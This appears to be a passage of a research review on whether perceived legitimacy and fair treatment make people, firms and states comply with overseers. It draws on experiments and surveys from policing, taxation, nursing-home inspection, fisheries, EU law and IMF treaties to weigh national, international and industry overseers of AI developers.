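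The decision to help or hinder the authority is a useful measure of legitimacy because it comes from people the authority has not targeted, whereas a citizen's own contribution may reflect fear of punishment. When everybody could see what the authority was doing, citizens gave more help to authorities on a fixed salary than to those who profited from the penalties, even after the researchers accounted for the citizens' own financial interests. Making the authority's decisions less visible reduced support for salaried authorities but not for those who profited from penalties, who had less support to begin with.

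*Punishment*, a review of research on why people and animals punish, describes a field experiment in Liberia that supports the same conclusion. Leaders raised cooperation by punishing when they received a flat fee for the job, but not when they personally benefited from the punishments.

These findings complicate one remedy from the AI regulation game, rewarding regulators for catching violators. A bonus for each violation gives inspectors a reason to look harder, but it may also make engineers less willing to help them. An inspector inside an AI company depends on that help, because the staff know which logs are missing and which version of a model the company really uses. An industry body has a different conflict of interest, since it gains by keeping its members happy. None of the lab games tested that problem, but a randomised trial in India did, by changing who paid pollution auditors.

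### The same rule under different authorities

Scenario experiments can vary the authority more freely than games can, but they measure only what people say they would do. In *Perceived legitimacy of authority influences rule endorsement and intent to comply*, Radkani, Qian and Saxe (2025) wrote 50 realistic rules, which an independent group of participants judged to range from very good to very bad. They presented the same rules as coming from either a legitimate or an illegitimate authority. People were more likely to endorse a rule, and to say they would follow it, when the authority was legitimate, whether the rule was good or bad.

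Radkani and colleagues suspect that people infer a rule's purpose from what they know about the authority behind it. An engineer who trusts an agency might read a demand for 30 days of access to a new model as a safety check, while a colleague who distrusts the agency might see an attempt to obtain trade secrets. They would then be responding to different interpretations of the same text. Radkani and colleagues also define legitimacy as a combination of impartiality, competence and benevolence, so the result does not isolate the effect of believing in an authority's right to rule.

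The largest scenario experiment, *Trust and Power as Determinants of Tax Compliance across 44 Nations* (Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues, 2019), asked 14,509 people to imagine themselves as taxpayers in an invented country whose tax authority was described as either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and either powerful or weak. Both trust and power increased the tax people said they would pay, in countries with very different political systems and levels of wealth. Trust mainly increased voluntary compliance, and power mainly increased enforced compliance.

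This experiment directly tested the slippery slope framework. Trust in the authorities and the authorities' power each made less difference when the other was already high, which supports the prediction that trust matters most where power is weak. However, participants only imagined being taxpayers, so the experiment measured acceptance when promising to pay cost them nothing.

### Fair treatment in the field

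The field trials vary procedural justice but keep the same authority. The first large one took place in Queensland, Australia, where police stop drivers at random to test their breath for alcohol. For *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (2012), Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues randomly assigned 60 of these roadside operations to ordinary practice or a new script. In the ordinary version, an officer told the driver how to blow into the device and said little else. Under the script, officers explained how many people die on the roads and why the police run the tests, asked for the driver's views on police priorities, and thanked the driver for something, such as wearing a seat belt. According to the University of Queensland, the scripted stops lasted about a minute and a half, roughly four times as long as usual.

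Officers handed out about 21,000 questionnaires, and drivers returned about 13 percent of them. Drivers who got the script were more satisfied with the police, by 0.18 standard deviations. They also reported complying more with the officer, but by only 0.07 standard deviations, which would move an average driver from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. They were 1.24 times as likely to say that their views on drinking and driving had changed. Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues (2013) found in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* that a single fair encounter also improved people's view of the police in general. All of these outcomes are questionnaire answers, so they don't show whether anyone drove drunk less often afterwards.

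An attempt to repeat the experiment in Scotland produced worse results than ordinary practice. MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, matched the country's 20 road policing units in pairs and randomly assigned them to ordinary practice or fair-treatment messages during a winter road safety campaign. Officers assigned to the messages carried a card listing points to make and gave each driver a leaflet. Relative to the ordinary-practice units, drivers' ratings of how fairly these officers had treated them fell by 0.19 points on the study's scale, and satisfaction fell by 0.21. Both results are significant only at the 10 percent level. The intervention had no detectable effect on the perceived legitimacy of the police.

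The trial had several weaknesses. Only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires (6.6 percent) came back. At least 80 percent of answers to each question about the encounter were already positive, and many officers had been explaining themselves to drivers long before the trial, so there was little room for improvement. Scottish stops also varied much more than breath tests in Queensland. Eight regional forces had merged into a single national one only months earlier, and officers had objected that a fixed script was too prescriptive. In a presentation on the trial, MacQueen and Bradford list police culture and fairness within the organisation among the problems they met. They later interviewed people about the failure for a 2016 paper. *Where did it all go wrong?* attributes the failure partly to poor implementation.

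An overseer of AI developers could have the same problem. If an agency tells its inspectors to listen to companies but treats the inspectors themselves as script readers, developers may notice. Developers who already get a reasonable hearing may also gain little from a more formal one.

A more intensive trial measured behaviour as well as attitudes. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, randomly assigned 28 officers and 120 high-crime places in three American cities to intensive training in fair treatment or to standard practice. When the trained officers patrolled their assigned places, they treated people more fairly and made many fewer arrests. Nearby residents were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. Recorded crime incidents fell by 14 percent relative to the comparison areas.

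Yet Weisburd and colleagues found no significant difference in how fair or legitimate residents considered the police. In Tyler's chain, fair treatment increases perceived legitimacy, which increases compliance, but in this trial treatment and compliance improved without a detectable change in perceived legitimacy. The survey may have missed the people who commit the crimes, whose opinion of the police may have changed even though their neighbours' did not. But the trained officers may also have prevented crime in another way, such as by spending their time differently. The trial is good evidence that training officers can change what happens in a neighbourhood, but much weaker evidence that legitimacy is the reason.

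Tax authorities can observe compliance more directly because they record who files and who pays. Wenzel (2006), in *A Letter from the Tax Office*, worked with the Australian Taxation Office to test two alternatives to its standard letter to taxpayers, one that gave a fuller explanation and one that showed more consideration. Both improved compliance compared with the standard letter. The authority and the legal obligation stayed the same, so the experiment comes close to changing only how fairly an overseer treats people. However, the explanatory letter may have worked partly by making it easier for people to understand what they had to do.

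### Does fair treatment make people obey?

In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that nobody had yet shown that fair treatment causes people to obey the law. Surveys regularly find that people who think the police treat them fairly also consider the police legitimate and say they obey the law. But another factor, such as a law-abiding temperament, could explain all three. People with that temperament will tend to have pleasant encounters with the police, think well of them and commit few offences. Causation might also run the other way, because officers are probably more polite to people who cooperate.

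To meet their objection, a researcher has to change how an authority behaves, show that people notice the change, and then show that they comply more because of what they noticed. A trial that measures only people's opinions provides only part of this evidence, as does a survey that finds a strong link between people's opinions and their own reports of good behaviour.

Tyler defended his account the same year, in *Procedural Justice and Policing*, as a sound basis for reform. The best experimental support for that defence concerns attitudes. The Queensland trial used random assignment, so temperament cannot explain why drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. Tyler co-wrote the 2013 analysis of that trial. *Legitimacy in Policing* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 30 studies from Australia, the United States and England, and found that police efforts to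 increase legitimacy had a significant effect on public satisfaction and confidence. The Scottish result shows that such efforts can fail, but it does not overturn these findings.

The reply is less convincing on behaviour. The multicity trial, which Telep helped to run, is the most ambitious attempt to fill the gap, and it found less crime but not greater legitimacy. Wenzel's letters did affect compliance, but the effect could have come from recipients' understanding as much as from respect. The voting games measure behaviour well, but they give people a vote, which is stronger than voice. A voter helps to decide, whereas a company with voice only gets a hearing before somebody else decides.

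Nagin and Telep's objection therefore still holds for compliance, although it is now weaker for attitudes. An AI overseer that gives developers a fair hearing can reasonably expect fewer complaints, but it has less reason to expect that developers will stop doing things it cannot see.

### From students, farmers and drivers to AI developers

These experiments usually compare a rule or enforcer that participants chose with one that chance imposed on them. None compares a national overseer with an international one. An AI company has no vote in its country's legislature and would have none in a body made up of states, so both would impose rules on it from outside. The industry body is the overseer most like the groups in the voting games, because its members might vote on its rules. For that body, the results suggest that companies that wanted a rule would comply with it more if they had adopted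 it together, but they provide little evidence of a similar benefit among companies that lost the vote.

Dal Bó and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to national democracy, since their groups had only four members. Group size is less of a problem for AI, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. But the group members in the experiment were individuals, and a feeling of obligation may not survive the bargaining inside a company.

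These experiments also involved far less money than an AI company has at stake. Students at Brown earned about 25 dollars for a session, and a Ugandan farmer divided half a day's wage in each round. In a simple model, a firm complies when the cost of complying (c) is no greater than the expected penalty (pF) plus its felt duty to obey (L). A duty large enough to affect choices over a few dollars may be trivial when complying means letting a rival release first. Nobody knows whether L grows with the stakes. If it does not, laboratory results will overstate how much the source of a rule matters to a company under competition.

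Unlike AI specialists, ordinary players also have no expert opinion of their own about the rule. A driver rarely has a technical opinion about breath testing, but an engineer may be convinced that a required benchmark measures nothing useful. Her opinion could weaken the source effect if she judges the rule by its content, or strengthen it if she defers only to bodies whose expertise she respects. The existing experiments don't show which of these happens.

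No published experiment appears to give software or AI developers the same guideline and randomly vary who issued it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), by Andrew McNamara and colleagues, comes closest. It gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas and told only some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The code made no observable difference to their decisions. The experiment did not test the code under another body's name, so it cannot show whether the source affected this result. Experiments that invoke international law do compare sources, but their participants are mostly ordinary citizens.

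Researchers could run a suitable experiment without much difficulty. They could hire engineers for a paid programming task and give them a guideline that requires an inconvenient step, such as writing up every failed safety test. They would attribute the guideline to a national agency for some engineers, an international body for others and an industry association for the rest, then record who followed it when nobody seemed to be checking. If half the engineers complied under one overseer and 60 percent under another, the researchers would need about 385 engineers per overseer, or about 1,150 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

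## Surveys of regulated professionals and firms

Researchers can survey people whom a real authority inspects, fines or shuts down, but they don't control which authority each person faces. They typically ask people under a single overseer how fair or legitimate they find it, then check whether those who rate it higher comply more.

### The Chicago panel and later studies

Tyler's theory of fair treatment and obedience rests on a panel survey, in which the same people are interviewed more than once. *Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991) reports that interviewers spoke by telephone with 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents in the spring of 1984 and questioned 804 of them again a year later. This design can show whether people's views of the police and courts change before their behaviour does.

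Tyler reports in *Obeying the Law in America* that legitimacy and morality both influenced everyday compliance when he compared them with the perceived risk of punishment. But the residents reported their own compliance, and only 291 people in the second round had had a serious encounter with the police or courts. Hamilton considers the panel the study's great strength, but warns that the most complex models use the smallest samples and that other causal models might fit the data equally well. She considers the results of these complex models the most in need of replication.

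Many researchers have since run similar surveys. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combines 64 studies covering 95 samples and about 112,000 people. Most of the studies concerned the police, but some covered courts, prisons or tax offices. Only 12 of the 95 samples came from longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time.

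| Average correlation between | All samples | Longitudinal samples |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Procedural justice and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

People who consider an authority fair usually consider it legitimate too, but neither opinion strongly predicts whether they obey the law. The correlation between perceived legitimacy and compliance is 0.14, so perceived legitimacy accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in compliance. In the European Social Survey, which supplied 27 of the samples, the correlation ranged from roughly zero in Ukraine and Bulgaria to 0.17 in Ireland and Spain.

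The link between legitimacy and compliance was stronger in the longitudinal studies, even though correlations usually weaken when time passes between two measurements. Correcting for unpublished results lowered the correlation only to 0.19. Once Walters and Bolger took legitimacy into account, fair treatment had no remaining link with compliance in these studies. We would expect this result from Tyler's chain if fair treatment works entirely by increasing legitimacy.

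An earlier study by Walters, which followed 1,142 young men with long records of delinquency, casts doubt on the first step in that chain, from perceived fairness to legitimacy. How fair the men thought the authorities were at age 18 did not predict how legitimate they considered them at 19, but belief in their legitimacy at 18 did predict perceived fairness at 19. Walters suspected that the legitimacy questions mostly measured a stable attitude towards authority in general.

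Such an attitude resembles the law-abiding temperament in Nagin and Telep's objection, and it would be a serious problem for anyone using these surveys to choose an overseer for AI. If some engineers resent all authority, perceived legitimacy would predict compliance in a survey about a national agency, but replacing that agency with an international inspectorate would change nobody's behaviour.

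Identification with a community may also explain part of the link. The American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness Works* (2015) highlights a study in which Kristina Murphy, Ben Bradford and Jonathan Jackson surveyed 359 Australian tax offenders three times. Perceived legitimacy and social identity both helped explain the link between fair treatment and later tax compliance, and identity mattered slightly more. This finding supports the group-value account.

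### Inspectors in Australian nursing homes

Regulated organisations have more at stake than most of Tyler's respondents, and they have managers who can absorb or pass on a regulator's demands. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) reports a study of nursing homes around Australia's four largest metropolitan centres, which it describes as the first quantitative test of whether procedural justice affects corporate compliance.

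In 1987 the federal government took over the inspection of these homes from the states. It also replaced the old rules with 31 new standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety, so the takeover was not a natural test of the source effect. Teams of at least two inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, rated it on every standard, and discussed the ratings with the staff. Makkai and Braithwaite counted the standards each home met, and compared two inspections, usually 18 to 20 months apart, to see whether compliance had improved.

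They asked the directors of the homes about six aspects of fairness:

- consistency between homes
- accuracy of the ratings
- the chance to get mistakes corrected
- control, meaning the director's influence over the process and the result
- impartiality
- respect for the director's rights

Accuracy was largely separate from the other five, so they combined those five into one score from 0 to 10. The score did not significantly predict improvement. Each extra point was associated with 0.15 more standards met (standard error 0.20). The data are consistent with no effect, but also with a difference of about five standards between the lowest and highest scores.

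When the aspects were tested separately, only control predicted improvement. Homes improved more when their directors felt that inspectors had listened to them and that what they said had influenced the ratings. Testing the aspects this way gives roughly a one in four chance that at least one will look significant by luck. But Makkai and Braithwaite had expected control to matter most, partly from watching 58 inspections. Few directors had experience of appeals, and most already considered the inspectors impartial.

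The directors' estimates of the chance and severity of punishment did not predict improvement, so deterrence did no better than the combined fairness score. An earlier analysis of the same programme, *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991), found some evidence that homes complied more when their directors expected inspectors to detect violations, but no evidence that the likelihood or severity of punishment mattered.

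Praise was the best predictor of improvement. Homes improved more when their inspectors reported often giving credit and encouragement, and a difference of one standard deviation in praise was associated with about one and a half more standards met. Praise differs from procedural justice, since an inspector can be fair without giving praise.

Resentment can also affect what an organisation does after it formally complies. An executive at an American nursing home trade association told the researchers that homes pay fines they consider unfair by cutting spending on food or medical supplies, never by reducing profits. An AI company that resented an overseer might similarly pay for a mandatory test by cutting its voluntary safety research, and records of compliance with the test would not show the cut.

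### Three weaknesses, seen in one study

The nursing home study is better designed than most surveys of its kind, but its most serious weakness is possible reverse causation, in which compliance affects people's opinion of the overseer instead of the other way round. Makkai and Braithwaite asked most of their fairness questions after the second inspection. A director who had just received better ratings may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners. This could produce the link between control and improvement even if listening had no effect.

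Reverse causation should also have inflated the link between improvement and the combined fairness score. Makkai and Braithwaite still found no significant link, which makes that result more credible.

Regulators may also treat those who already comply differently, as police officers probably do. In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite (1994) found that trust between inspectors and nursing homes was associated with improved compliance, but also that inspectors were more distrustful of homes at risk of slipping into poor care. Some of the trust may therefore have been a response to good care.

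Shared-method bias arises when the same person answers both sets of questions in the same survey. A cheerful director, for example, may give favourable answers to everything. This bias may be large in the nursing home data, where the combined fairness score had a correlation of 0.54 with the directors' self-reported satisfaction with the inspection programme but did not significantly predict the inspectors' ratings. The directors' satisfaction may genuinely depend on fairness, but a researcher who had asked only the directors would have formed a much more favourable picture of procedural justice.

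Even a small bias could produce correlations as large as those in the pooled studies. Suppose fairness and compliance are unrelated, but respondents' wish to look respectable accounts for 14 percent of the variation in their answers about each. The two sets of answers will then have a correlation of 0.14.

Self-reports of compliance can also be wrong because people may forget, misunderstand or hide their violations. Someone who respects an authority may be more ashamed to admit disobeying it, which would make legitimacy appear to increase compliance. Makkai and Braithwaite instead used inspectors' ratings of nursing homes, and independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed closely. But inspectors see only what is visible on the day they visit, so studies of unobserved compliance usually have to rely on self-reports.

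### When people doubt the rule itself

An AI engineer may accept an agency's authority but think that one of its tests is useless. *Nurturing regulatory compliance* (Murphy, Tyler and Curtis, 2009) separates the legitimacy of an authority from the legitimacy of the laws it enforces, using surveys on taxation, social security and law enforcement. In all three, fair treatment mattered more for compliance among people who questioned the law than among those who accepted it.

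This fits Tyler's theory, since people who agree with a law need no further reason to obey it. If the pattern holds for AI, fair treatment would help most with engineers who object to a test on technical grounds. However, people who accept a law may comply so consistently that there is little variation for fair treatment to explain. The surveys also compared people whom similar authorities had treated differently, so the result is more about how an overseer behaves than who the overseer is.

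### Fishers under national and European rules

Many fishers follow the rules even though violations are rarely detected. *Blue Water Crime* (Kuperan and Sutinen, 1998) reports that the chance of detection is typically below 1 percent. In one fishery off the northeastern United States, the worst offenders took in about $15,000 per trip from illegal fishing, while typical penalties ranged from $3,000 to $15,000. At a 1 percent chance of detection, even a $15,000 penalty has an expected cost of only $150. Yet between 50 and 90 percent of fishers normally comply. Something besides deterrence must restrain them, such as a sense of duty, habit or the opinion of their neighbours.

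Kuperan and Sutinen interviewed 318 trawler fishermen in Malaysia, where the government bans trawlers within five miles of the coast. About 75 percent admitted fishing inside that limit. They were more likely to do so if the catch was much more valuable inshore, if they thought many others were breaking the rule, and if they scored low on a test of moral reasoning.

Questions about legitimacy gave inconsistent results. Fishermen who thought the rule benefited everyone, or was meant to reduce conflict among fishermen, were less likely to break it. But those who agreed that the government was "doing the right thing" by restricting fishing areas were more likely to break it. Kuperan and Sutinen suggest that violators support the ban because it keeps their competitors away from the fish. An AI company could similarly support a training limit that it planned to evade but expected its rivals to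 follow.

The wording may also explain this result, since the question is about the government's policy and not its right to impose one. *Toward a Theory of Compliance in State Regulated Livelihoods*, which compares fisheries in richer and poorer countries, separates belief in the lawmaker's authority from moral support for the law's content.

Having a say was more clearly linked to compliance. Fishermen who thought the government considered their views when it wrote the rules spent fewer days in the forbidden zone, but they were no less likely to enter it at least once.

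In the European Union, a more distant authority sets the limits. *An investigation of factors affecting compliance with fisheries regulations* (Hatcher, Thébaud and colleagues, 1998) describes how EU catch limits reached British skippers in the 1990s. The common fisheries policy required the UK government to keep landings of important fish stocks within national quotas. The government allocated most of each quota to producers' organisations, to which most of the fleet belonged, and these set limits for their members. The government set the limits for boats outside the organisations.

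*Factors affecting compliance with fishery regulations*, by Hatcher, Jaffry and colleagues, reports interviews with 69 skippers in an unnamed English region in the winter of 1997–98. Of the 68 who answered, 50 (about 74 percent) admitted landing more fish than their quota allowed, almost the same share as in Malaysia. The rules and potential profits differed too much for the comparison to support precise conclusions about the EU, but it does show that a national rule can be broken as widely as one made far away.

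The researchers also asked skippers whether the UK government had a duty to restrict catches because it belonged to the EU. Exactly half of both compliant and non-compliant skippers agreed. The answer still had no significant link with compliance after the researchers accounted for other factors. Skippers who felt involved in designing and running the quota system were more likely to comply, as were those who thought people should obey quotas even if they were unfair. The behaviour of other skippers was another strong predictor.

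This is weak evidence that the EU's role made no difference. A skipper could agree that EU membership obliged the government to restrict catches and still deny that the EU had any right to limit his own. The statistical model also used 11 explanatory variables, and only 18 skippers in the sample complied, so a few more interviews could easily change its estimates. In the unadjusted data, 56 percent of compliers and 74 percent of violators felt uninvolved or ignored, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample.

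The English quota system also allowed a more direct study of the source effect. A skipper who exceeded his limit committed an offence if he was outside the producers' organisations, but broke only an industry body's private rules if he was a member. Both groups hid the excess by falsifying their landing declarations. Hatcher and colleagues saw signs that skippers viewed the legitimacy of their own organisations quite differently from that of the EU or the UK government. But their sample had only 12 skippers outside the organisations, so a comparison of the two groups would reliably detect a difference in compliance only if it was at least about 40 percentage points.

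The same team later published its analysis in *Normative and Social Influences Affecting Compliance with Fishery Regulations* (Hatcher, Jaffry and colleagues, 2000), which criticises policies that rely only on deterrence. Research elsewhere supports that criticism but doesn't separate the effect of legitimacy from those of other factors. *Regulatory Compliance in Lake Victoria Fisheries* (2010) found evidence for deterrence among Tanzanian fishers, but could explain much more of their behaviour by adding morality, peer pressure, perceived legitimacy and involvement. *Enforcement and compliance with fisheries regulations in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines* also concludes that deterrence only partly explains compliance.

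Danish fishers worked under the same European policy as the English skippers. In *Important factors influencing rule compliance in fisheries*, Jesper Raakjær Nielsen and Christoph Mathiesen (2003) found that several factors influenced their compliance, including economic gain, the risk of detection, the behaviour of other fishers, involvement in making the rules, and whether a rule suited the way people fished. Either the Danish government or the EU could write a rule that suited them badly, though a more distant authority may be more likely to do so.

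### Does distance matter?

None of the fisheries studies compares the same rule under a national and an international authority, so they cannot show whether an authority's distance matters apart from the content of its rules. They do suggest that any effect of distance may come from a loss of involvement. In *What do fishermen really think?*, Bennett argues that European fishers will cooperate only if they feel that they belong and are involved, now that people who do not fish manage the major fisheries. An international overseer could offer more involvement than a national one, but it would have to arrange this across many countries and companies.

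Contact with the overseer may matter too. In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, Rorie and colleagues gave professionals hypothetical business situations with varied details. Perceptions of fairness and legitimacy helped predict how they said they would respond on environmental matters, but only when managers dealt directly with regulators. Like other scenario experiments, the study measured only intentions.

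If real companies behave the same way, an international AI institution that works entirely through national governments might gain little compliance from its own reputation. An institution that sent its own inspectors would have more chances to earn or lose respect.

### Scientists and their institutions

Research scientists are closer to AI researchers than fishers are, because they too work quite independently and make many decisions that nobody else sees. For *Scientists' Perceptions of Organizational Justice and Self-Reported Misbehaviors*, Brian Martinson and colleagues (2006) surveyed American scientists about how fairly they felt treated and whether they had done things that compromise the integrity of research. Scientists who perceived more unfairness, whether in procedures or in rewards such as recognition for their work, reported more misbehaviour.

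The study measures an outcome on the top rung of the ladder, because it asked scientists about conduct that colleagues and funders might never discover. But it has all three weaknesses described above. The same scientists reported their treatment and their misbehaviour at the same time, and those who had misbehaved had a reason to describe the system as unfair. The unfairness also concerned the institutions that employ and reward scientists, so the study may be better evidence of how an AI company's treatment of its engineers affects their conduct than of whether they would obey an outside overseer.

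A more recent survey used a method that reduces one of these problems. In *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 6,800 researchers in the Netherlands. For questions about fabricating or falsifying data, they used a randomised response method, in which chance determines whether a person answers truthfully or gives a fixed answer. Nobody can tell which kind of answer an individual gave, but researchers know the odds, so they can estimate how many people have committed misconduct.

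Reported misconduct was less common among researchers who subscribed more strongly to scientific norms and among those who thought reviewers were likely to detect it. Belief in the norms and fear of detection may both restrain scientists, though the survey cannot show that either causes better conduct. A survey of AI engineers could use the same method to ask about unreported safety failures, which would protect respondents from both their employers and the overseer.

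### Physicians and the bodies that issue guidelines

Few surveys ask the same professionals about several rule-makers. *Internists' Attitudes about Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Sean Tunis and colleagues, 1994) asked about 1,500 members of the American College of Physicians, the professional society for internal medicine specialists. About 82 percent had confidence in the College's guidelines, compared with 6 percent for those of the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield.

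The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but legitimacy is only one possible explanation. The physicians had chosen to join the society they were rating. They may also have thought that it had more medical knowledge than the insurer, or that the insurer wanted to save money at their patients' expense. The two bodies' guidelines also differed in content. The survey measures only stated support, the lowest level of acceptance.

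A professional society also differs from an oversight body run by AI companies. Its members are individuals, and it can claim to speak for their professional standards even when these conflict with an employer's interests. If AI engineers resemble the physicians, they might trust guidelines from a society of engineers much more than those from an association of their employers. Many debates about industry self-regulation don't distinguish between the two.

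Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) came closer to separating the effect of the source from that of the content in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They sent internists summaries of invented drug trials and randomly varied both the quality of the methods and the stated source of funding. The odds that physicians would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had, even when the methods were equally rigorous.

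The source therefore affected how experts responded to identical technical information in a field they knew well, which suggests that specialists don't look only at content. But the physicians were deciding whether to believe a result, not whether to obey an order. An engineer who ignores a safety benchmark because a competitor paid for it may likewise suspect bias, without having any view on who has the right to impose the benchmark.

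## How states and citizens respond to international rules

International bodies usually reach companies through governments. Whether an AI developer follows an international limit therefore depends partly on whether its government keeps its commitments and partly on whether voters and business leaders tolerate them.

### Who breaks European law

All European Union member states have the same overseer, the European Commission. It opens proceedings against states that it thinks have broken EU law, and it can take them to the EU's court. *Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) uses more than 6,300 violations to test three explanations of why some states break EU law more often than others.

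| Explanation | Prediction | What represented it in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Powerful states violate more, because they can withstand pressure | Economic size and voting power in the EU |
| Management | States with weak administrations violate more, because they cannot apply the rules | Efficiency of the bureaucracy |
| Legitimacy | States whose citizens accept the EU and its law violate less | Public support for the EU and for the rule of law |

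Power and bureaucratic capacity both affected compliance, especially in combination. Powerful states broke EU law most, and small countries with efficient bureaucracies complied best. The United Kingdom, then a member, had about as much political power as Italy but a much better record, which Börzel and colleagues attribute to its more efficient civil service. Their conclusions combine two explanations that had been presented as rivals, enforcement (Downs and colleagues) and management (Chayes and Chayes), and leave out legitimacy.

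Tanja Börzel's *Why Noncompliance* (2021) extends the data to 2017 and reports that the states most critical of the EU comply better than those that support it. Denmark, for example, has one of the best compliance records. Börzel still explains noncompliance by power and capacity, but adds politicisation, meaning political controversy over EU rules. Violations are concentrated in areas where the EU tries to protect citizens' rights, and they have become less common since the 1990s, even though the EU has gained members and laws.

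This is evidence against the idea that states comply better with a popular international overseer. But public support is a crude measure of legitimacy, since the officials who apply a law may think differently from voters. Critical governments may also bargain harder before a law passes and end up with rules that suit them. And the records include only the violations that the Commission noticed and pursued. They were also inconsistent at first. The individual cases Börzel coded by hand did not add up to the Commission's published totals, and the Commission gave her data from its own database on condition that she not use her hand-coded data.

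Governments that break EU law seldom reject the EU's authority. According to Börzel, they usually argue that a law does not apply to the case at hand, or that the Commission has misunderstood what it requires. Italy, Greece, Hungary and Poland went further during the recent crises over the euro, migration and the rule of law, and denied that the EU had any right to interfere. If AI companies behave like most member states, they will dispute what an international overseer's rules cover far more often than its right to make them. A company's low opinion of the overseer could still affect how hard it looks for loopholes.

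*Global Legitimacy Crises*, a 2022 book by Thomas Sommerer and colleagues, compares open challenges to 32 international organisations over three decades and finds that they had positive as well as negative consequences. The two were linked in the book's case studies of the World Trade Organization and the UN climate convention. A crisis can activate an organisation's supporters as well as its opponents. However, the book examines effects on the organisations themselves, and one that survives a crisis may still have members that ignore its rules.

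### Do treaties change states or sort them?

Political scientists have debated selection at length under one provision of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble.

Countries that sign Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement promise to let people obtain foreign currency for ordinary international payments, such as those for imports. The IMF does not directly reward countries that sign or punish those that don't. Beth Simmons argued in 2000 that governments sign to reassure markets, because breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation more than abandoning a policy does. After controlling for other differences, she found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than non-signatories.

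Jana von Stein (2005) criticized Simmons's work in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, which reanalyzed the same data, covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent. But much of the change came before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. With other measured factors held constant, countries about to sign already behaved like countries that had signed.

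The IMF contributes to this pattern by encouraging countries to remove their restrictions first and then urging them to sign. Von Stein compares the problem to testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. Researchers can control for measurable differences, such as economic growth, but a government's determination to open its economy is hard to measure and probably affects both whether it signs and whether it complies. Von Stein built a statistical model that allows for such hidden factors. The estimated effect of signing fell by roughly half, and she concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

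Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A costly promise should deter governments that do not intend to keep it, and those that sign may later be tempted to break it but hold back because they promised. They also argued that if a government removes restrictions to prepare for signing, the treaty deserves some of the credit. They found that most of the gap between the two estimates came from other modelling choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restriction.

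For their own estimate, they paired new signatories with similar countries that had not signed. They could match 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. The countries in each pair had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and were alike in most other respects, including two rough indicators of political will: openness to capital flows and membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments. Because there were so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 43 points.

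Matching cannot account for unmeasured differences, and von Stein's model relies on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed. *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018) uses a model that allows for hidden factors with weaker assumptions about their distribution.

| Analysis | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions | How it handles selection |
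|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Up to 27 points | Controls for measured differences |
| Von Stein | About 13 points | Models hidden factors, with strict assumptions |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 24 points in the year after signing | Matches similar countries |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | About 6 points on average for signatories | Models hidden factors, with looser assumptions |

Braumoeller and colleagues conclude that both sides were partly right. They estimate that signing would have changed the behaviour of non-signatories by about 10.5 points, nearly twice as much as it changed that of signatories, so the countries that joined had less to change. The effect on signatories was small but lasted at least a decade.

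A long-lasting effect of 6 points seems the best of the four estimates, since it requires the weakest assumptions about factors nobody can observe. Simmons attributes the effect to governments' fear for their reputation in the markets. In the simple model of a firm's choice, that fear belongs with the penalty F rather than the felt duty L, so the effect is not one of legitimacy. A government could keep its promise out of that fear even if it thought the IMF had no right to regulate its currency.

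A change of government is a better test of a sense of duty, because the new leaders inherit a promise they did not make. A study co-written by T. Camber Warren found that when the executive moves to the left or right, the country's compliance with commitments of this kind also changes. This suggests that leaders who wanted a commitment are more bound by it than their successors are. AI companies also change leaders, and their safety commitments may depend on the executives who made them.

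### Telling citizens that a rule is international

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by choosing at random who hears that a policy breaks international law. They usually test ordinary citizens, on the theory that elected leaders will keep treaties if voters want them to. In the United States, appeals to international law usually increase support for compliance. *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, a review of this research, reports increases of 4 to 20 percentage points from arguments based on international law and norms.

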